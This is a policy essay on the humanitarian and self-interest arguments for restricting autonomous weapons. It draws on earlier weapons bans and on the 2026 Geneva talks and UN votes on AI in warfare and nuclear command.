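Most of the pressure for a treaty on AI weapons comes from people worried about the victims. Smaller states, the Red Cross and campaign groups have spent more than a decade asking for rules on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Their campaign belongs to the tradition of humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban weapons because of what they do to people. That tradition produced the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, both without the United States, Russia or China.

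### The case from the victims' side

The objection from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, begins with how an autonomous weapon picks a target. A soldier with a rifle picks out a person, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon gives it only a general description, and it strikes when its sensors find a match. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, according to an ICRC position paper (2026).

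This makes it harder to spare the people the law protects. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and not attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, asked how a weapon would spare injured soldiers when nobody is there to recognise that they are out of the fight.

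Accountability is a separate problem. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* stresses that the legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. But if a machine kills a family by mistake, the commander can say he did not choose the target, and the programmer can say she knew nothing about the village. Governments agreed in 2019 that people must keep responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but that principle does not settle which person a court should blame.

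The third objection is about dignity. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls the wider trend "digital dehumanisation" and warns of racial bias. Better engineering could reduce mistakes and perhaps bias, but it would not answer the complaint that no person decided that the particular victim should die. Sceptics can reply that a gunner shelling a map reference 30 kilometres away knows nothing about his victims either, and it is not obvious that they die with more dignity. The dignity objection seems strongest against weapons that pick out individuals, and weaker against those that attack tanks with people inside.

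### Two meanings of control

The humanitarian case overlaps a good deal with governments' own fear of losing control. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) traces all its concerns to the way these weapons "reduce a user's ability to control the use of force". It calls on states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Others would remain legal, but with limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the scale of their use.

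A general with no interest in humanitarian law might support the ban on unpredictable weapons because they could hit his own troops. Maurer also worried that a conflict might escalate because nobody had the time or means to switch a weapon off, which is the kind of loss of control that matters to governments.

The ICRC and governments mean slightly different things by control. For a government, a weapon is under control if it does what the country's leaders chose. The ICRC also wants a person to exercise judgement over the use of force. Suppose a dictator releases small drones that recognise faces, and they kill exactly the 500 dissidents on his list. He has kept control in the government's sense. The ICRC would ban the drones because they target people, and making them more reliable would only help him commit murder more effectively.

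A weapon can also endanger its own side without raising a major humanitarian objection. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. This was a serious failure for the weapon's owner, but nobody had attacked civilians, and campaigners have never treated the Patriot as a leading example of inhumanity. The United States kept it and tried to make it better at recognising friendly aircraft.

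Nobody controls whom a landmine kills, and it may kill decades after the war has ended. But concern for their own safety did little to make governments give mines up, because most of the dead were villagers in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. A state that lays mines abroad can lose control of them completely and hardly suffer for it. This is the main weakness of self-interest as a source of restraint, and it could apply to any autonomous weapon that a strong country uses far from home.

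### Is the landmine campaign a good model?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists who favour rules on autonomous weapons, argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that campaigners have copied methods that worked against landmines and cluster munitions but do not suit autonomous weapons. Anyone can recognise a landmine, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to a drone, a ship or a gun. By the 1990s, campaigners against landmines could also introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs to them, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had almost no victims to show when it began.

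The landmine campaign's main message, that the weapon cannot tell a soldier from a child, is also risky for a campaign against AI weapons. It will always be true of a simple mine, but might not remain true of an AI weapon. In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to put human dignity first. If the main objection is that machines make mistakes, a manufacturer can answer it by building a machine that makes fewer than soldiers do.

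The talks in Geneva have borne out the worry about definitions. Governments there have spent years on questions that a landmine conference never had to spend years on. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), they were still arguing in 2025 about what an autonomous weapon is. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most states wanted to drop it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify its target as well as select and attack it, because they feared the rules would otherwise cover guided missiles.

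Campaigners have two fairly good answers. One is that they no longer ask for a ban on a whole class of objects. The ICRC writes that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, and its proposed limits on area, duration and targets would apply to how a weapon is used, whatever it looks like. The other is that waiting for victims would defeat the purpose of acting before armies depend on the weapon. But the ICRC still cites the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as evidence that bans work, and much of its public argument is still about harm to civilians. So the campaign has moved towards Rosert and Sauer's position but kept its older message.

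Sauer has also argued from the interests of the states that would own the weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), he and the physicist Jürgen Altmann imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis. Each side has programmed its swarm to react within moments, because the slower one might be destroyed. Neither side can test how the two programs will interact, since that would require the enemy's software. One swarm might fire because sunlight glinting off metal looked like a missile launch, and the other would fire back before any person understood what was happening. Altmann and Sauer compare this to the sudden crashes that trading programs have caused on stock markets, but nobody could halt a battle the way an exchange can suspend trading.

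They also expect the weapons to spread easily, because much of the technology is commercial, and think swarms might eventually help a country find and attack an enemy's nuclear forces. If so, an early lead in autonomous weapons could leave a major power less safe.

An argument based on the fear of losing control might persuade a defence ministry that is unmoved by appeals to human dignity. Campaigners have little reason to reject it, and Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that helped to found Stop Killer Robots. But this argument supports narrower rules than the humanitarian one does. Two nuclear powers could ban swarms near each other's borders and still use them against insurgents who have none.

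### Which bans have the great powers joined?

The table shows which of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the main treaties that ban a type of weapon. The years are when states adopted the treaties or began to sign them.

| Ban | United States | Russia | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
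| Blinding lasers (1995) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | No | No | No | No | No |

The table is poor evidence that self-interest restrains states better than humanitarian concern does. The great powers all joined the ban on biological weapons, which can infect their owners, and stayed out of the later humanitarian treaties. But joining a treaty doesn't show that a state feared the weapon, or even that it obeyed the ban. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban while secretly expanding its programme.

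How diplomats negotiated the treaties also affected the result. They wrote the first three in forums that required consensus or something close to it, so a treaty that Washington or Moscow strongly opposed would probably never have appeared. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions bans left those forums because they did not want to wait for every state to agree, and the nuclear ban came from a UN conference that the nuclear powers boycotted. A table of finished treaties leaves out the agreements that great powers blocked, so it makes humanitarian campaigns look worse at attracting great powers than they are.

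Military value explains the pattern better than motive does. Chemical weapons are much less useful to the five than nuclear ones. Landmines and cluster munitions fall in between, and the five are split over whether to give them up. Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq only five years before it agreed to abandon them, so a moral campaign can make a major military power give up a weapon it still uses. But Britain and France could also count on a powerful ally, the United States, which kept both weapons.

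### Why blinding lasers don't fit

Fear of losing control cannot explain why all five permanent members of the UN Security Council banned blinding lasers, because a laser beam goes where its owner points it and does not drift, spread or act by itself. Sweden and the ICRC had campaigned against these weapons for years, arguing that it is needlessly cruel to blind a soldier for life when an army only has to put him out of the fight. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale and the US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that October, the same month that states adopted the ban.

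This example is evidence against the view that moral appeals never influence great powers. The ICRC cites it as a precedent because governments acted before the weapon was in wide use.

Still, the great powers gave up very little. The treaty covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and they do not break the treaty if one of these accidentally blinds someone. Governments also had selfish reasons to agree. A cheap laser could end the career of a pilot who had cost millions to train, and the United States had more such pilots to lose than anyone else. But that is a fear of what enemies might do, rather than of losing control of one's own weapon. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that great powers limit only weapons they might lose control of, but it doesn't show whether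 compassion would have been enough if the lasers had been more useful.

Autonomous weapons are further along than blinding lasers were when states banned them. The ICRC describes them as "already a reality", though Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones that can strike by themselves have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. Armies are developing autonomous weapons and expect a great deal from them.

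### Influence beyond the members, and members who leave

Supporters of humanitarian treaties say the treaties change the behaviour of states that never join. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama restricted their use to the defence of South Korea. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, after orders fell and the weapons became politically awkward.

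This influence is easy to reverse, however. President Trump lifted the restriction on mines in 2020 and President Biden restored it two years later. Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and in 2024 agreed to send anti-personnel mines. It is also hard to know how much the treaties had achieved before that. For most of those years the United States was fighting insurgents with mobile forces and had little use for minefields, so it might have stopped laying mines anyway.

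Among members, the cluster munitions ban has held up better. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) reports that these weapons killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 87 per cent of them civilians. The known users were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which had joined the treaty. This may be because the treaty restrains its members, or because states that expect to need the weapon don't join.

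The second explanation has become more plausible. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia, then announced that they would leave the landmine treaty. That treaty requires six months' notice, and all five withdrawals have since taken effect.

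A state at war can't have its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty take effect until the war is over. This was a problem for Ukraine, which announced its withdrawal in June 2025 and then tried to suspend its obligations. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls that attempt unlawful. Landmine casualties worldwide had meanwhile reached a four-year high, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty*.

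After Russia, which had never joined the treaty, invaded a neighbour, these governments decided that they needed mines, not that mines had become less cruel. Humanitarian restraint therefore seems to have much the same weakness as restraint from fear, since both give way when a government thinks it badly needs the weapon. But a state that wants to leave a treaty has to say so publicly, months in advance, and explain why. More than 150 countries still belong to the landmine treaty.

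### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

By the autumn of 2026 a large majority of states wanted to start negotiating. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the Geneva forum to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 and against one in 2025, when China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the US change partly to the new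 administration, which suggests that even a great power can change its view of these weapons.

Without a great power leading them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the issue then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

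The conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it should be legally binding only after the group has finished. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against defence needs. In the same week, American officials were describing the Shenzhen understanding with China on human involvement.

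The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she granted that the glass might be half empty. The mandate did advance slightly, since the experts previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and are now supposed to write the instrument. But the United States and Russia gave up nothing by agreeing, because either can still block the text in 2028.

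The experts' chairman has already drafted a text with the two levels that the ICRC wants, bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. In 2025 most states accepted its central phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which is vague enough to suit both humanitarian lawyers and generals who fear losing control of their own weapons. The disagreement is over whether such control is a legal duty. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say that the laws of war already require it, while the United States treats it as useful guidance.

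### A vote on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on a Mexican-led resolution about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The resolution demands that people keep "control and oversight" of those systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026).

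The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the nine were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The first six have nuclear weapons, and they appeared to be voting against human control of them. China, which had promised such control jointly with the United States a year earlier, did not vote against the resolution.

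The result is odd because Britain, France and the United States had made much the same promise in 2022. They probably still oppose letting a machine start a nuclear war but disliked how the resolution framed the issue. It "demands" rather than invites, and it twice ties human control to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, which none of them is planning.

Another, less innocent explanation is that the text might have hampered plans to use AI for warning and analysis, because it covers whole command and communications systems and not just the decision to launch. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes Washington's familiar objection to centralised global control of AI, but that objection concerned a broader resolution on military AI, so it does not settle the question.

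The vote is a warning for anyone choosing between the two cases for restraint. Nuclear powers will offer a limit that protects them when they can write it themselves, but may reject nearly the same limit when states without nuclear weapons demand it as a step towards disarmament. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise finds that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states holds the resolution back.

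### Whom does each case leave out?

Humanitarian campaigners can fairly object that restraint based on self-interest mainly protects the powerful. President Nixon appealed to public repugnance at chemical weapons but kept them because they did what the army wanted. Italy used gas against Ethiopians, who could not retaliate with gas. An agreement among the United States, China and Russia to avoid weapons that might start a war between them would do nothing for people in a country none of the three fears. Those people might even be worse off if engineers made autonomous weapons more reliable to reassure their own governments, because those governments would probably use them more.

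The objection can be taken too far, because some dangers to the owner are dangers to everyone. People in Kenya or Peru would benefit from a lower risk of nuclear war or a runaway AI system even if nobody in Washington or Beijing had considered them. Restraint based on self-interest protects outsiders when the harm would spread widely enough to reach the weapon's owner, but not when it would be confined to the place attacked.

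The opposite objection is that moral appeals fail to bring in the states that matter most. Many of the 163 countries that voted for negotiations have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, and a treaty among them would not remove any American or Russian drones. Public support doesn't solve this problem, because people can endorse a treaty in a survey without giving anything up. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents wanted an international treaty to control AI weapons.

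This objection is weaker than it sounds. In September 2025 France, a nuclear power with a large arms industry, and 41 other states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations, though they did not insist that the result be binding. Exporters, insurers and banks also pay attention to treaties that their own governments have signed. And in a country that might otherwise buy such weapons for its police or to fight rebels, a humanitarian treaty would limit the very uses that worry campaigners. But such a treaty cannot reassure one great power about another.

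### Can the two be combined?

Both cases condemn unpredictable weapons, so these are the obvious place to start a ban. But no government will call its own weapons unpredictable, so a ban would mean little unless states also agreed on how to test a weapon before using it and what counts as failure. To prove that a weapon had passed, a state would have to show others something about its software, which is awkward for the same reasons that inspections of other weapons are rare.

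The two cases might also support each other over time. Fear of losing control should fade as engineers improve the machines, but the objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill would remain. This seems to be roughly what happened with biological weapons. Doubts about control helped to persuade the American government to give them up, and general disgust at spreading disease would make it very hard to return to them, even if scientists could now design a germ whose spread they could control.

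Combining the arguments in one treaty is risky for campaigners. The United States and Russia might accept a rule against unpredictable weapons, remove the ban on weapons that target people, then cite the treaty as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

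But states can use more than one treaty. In 1996 the Geneva forum agreed rules on landmines that the United States, Russia and China all later accepted. Mines had to be detectable, and anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a small allowance for failures. The self-destruct rule was about control, rather like the one-hour limit on drifting mines in 1907. Campaigners thought the 1996 rules far too weak, and the following year they won a complete ban in a separate treaty. Britain, France and many others have belonged to both.

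Autonomous weapons could go the same way as landmines. The great powers might accept limits on where and for how long the weapons operate, and a requirement that someone can always switch them off. States that want to ban autonomous weapons that target people could do so in a separate, stronger treaty, either through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as Bruun and colleagues note. This would still leave civilians exposed where they most need protection. Russia, for example, accepted the 1996 rules on landmines but not the full ban, and has laid mines across much of eastern and southern Ukraine.
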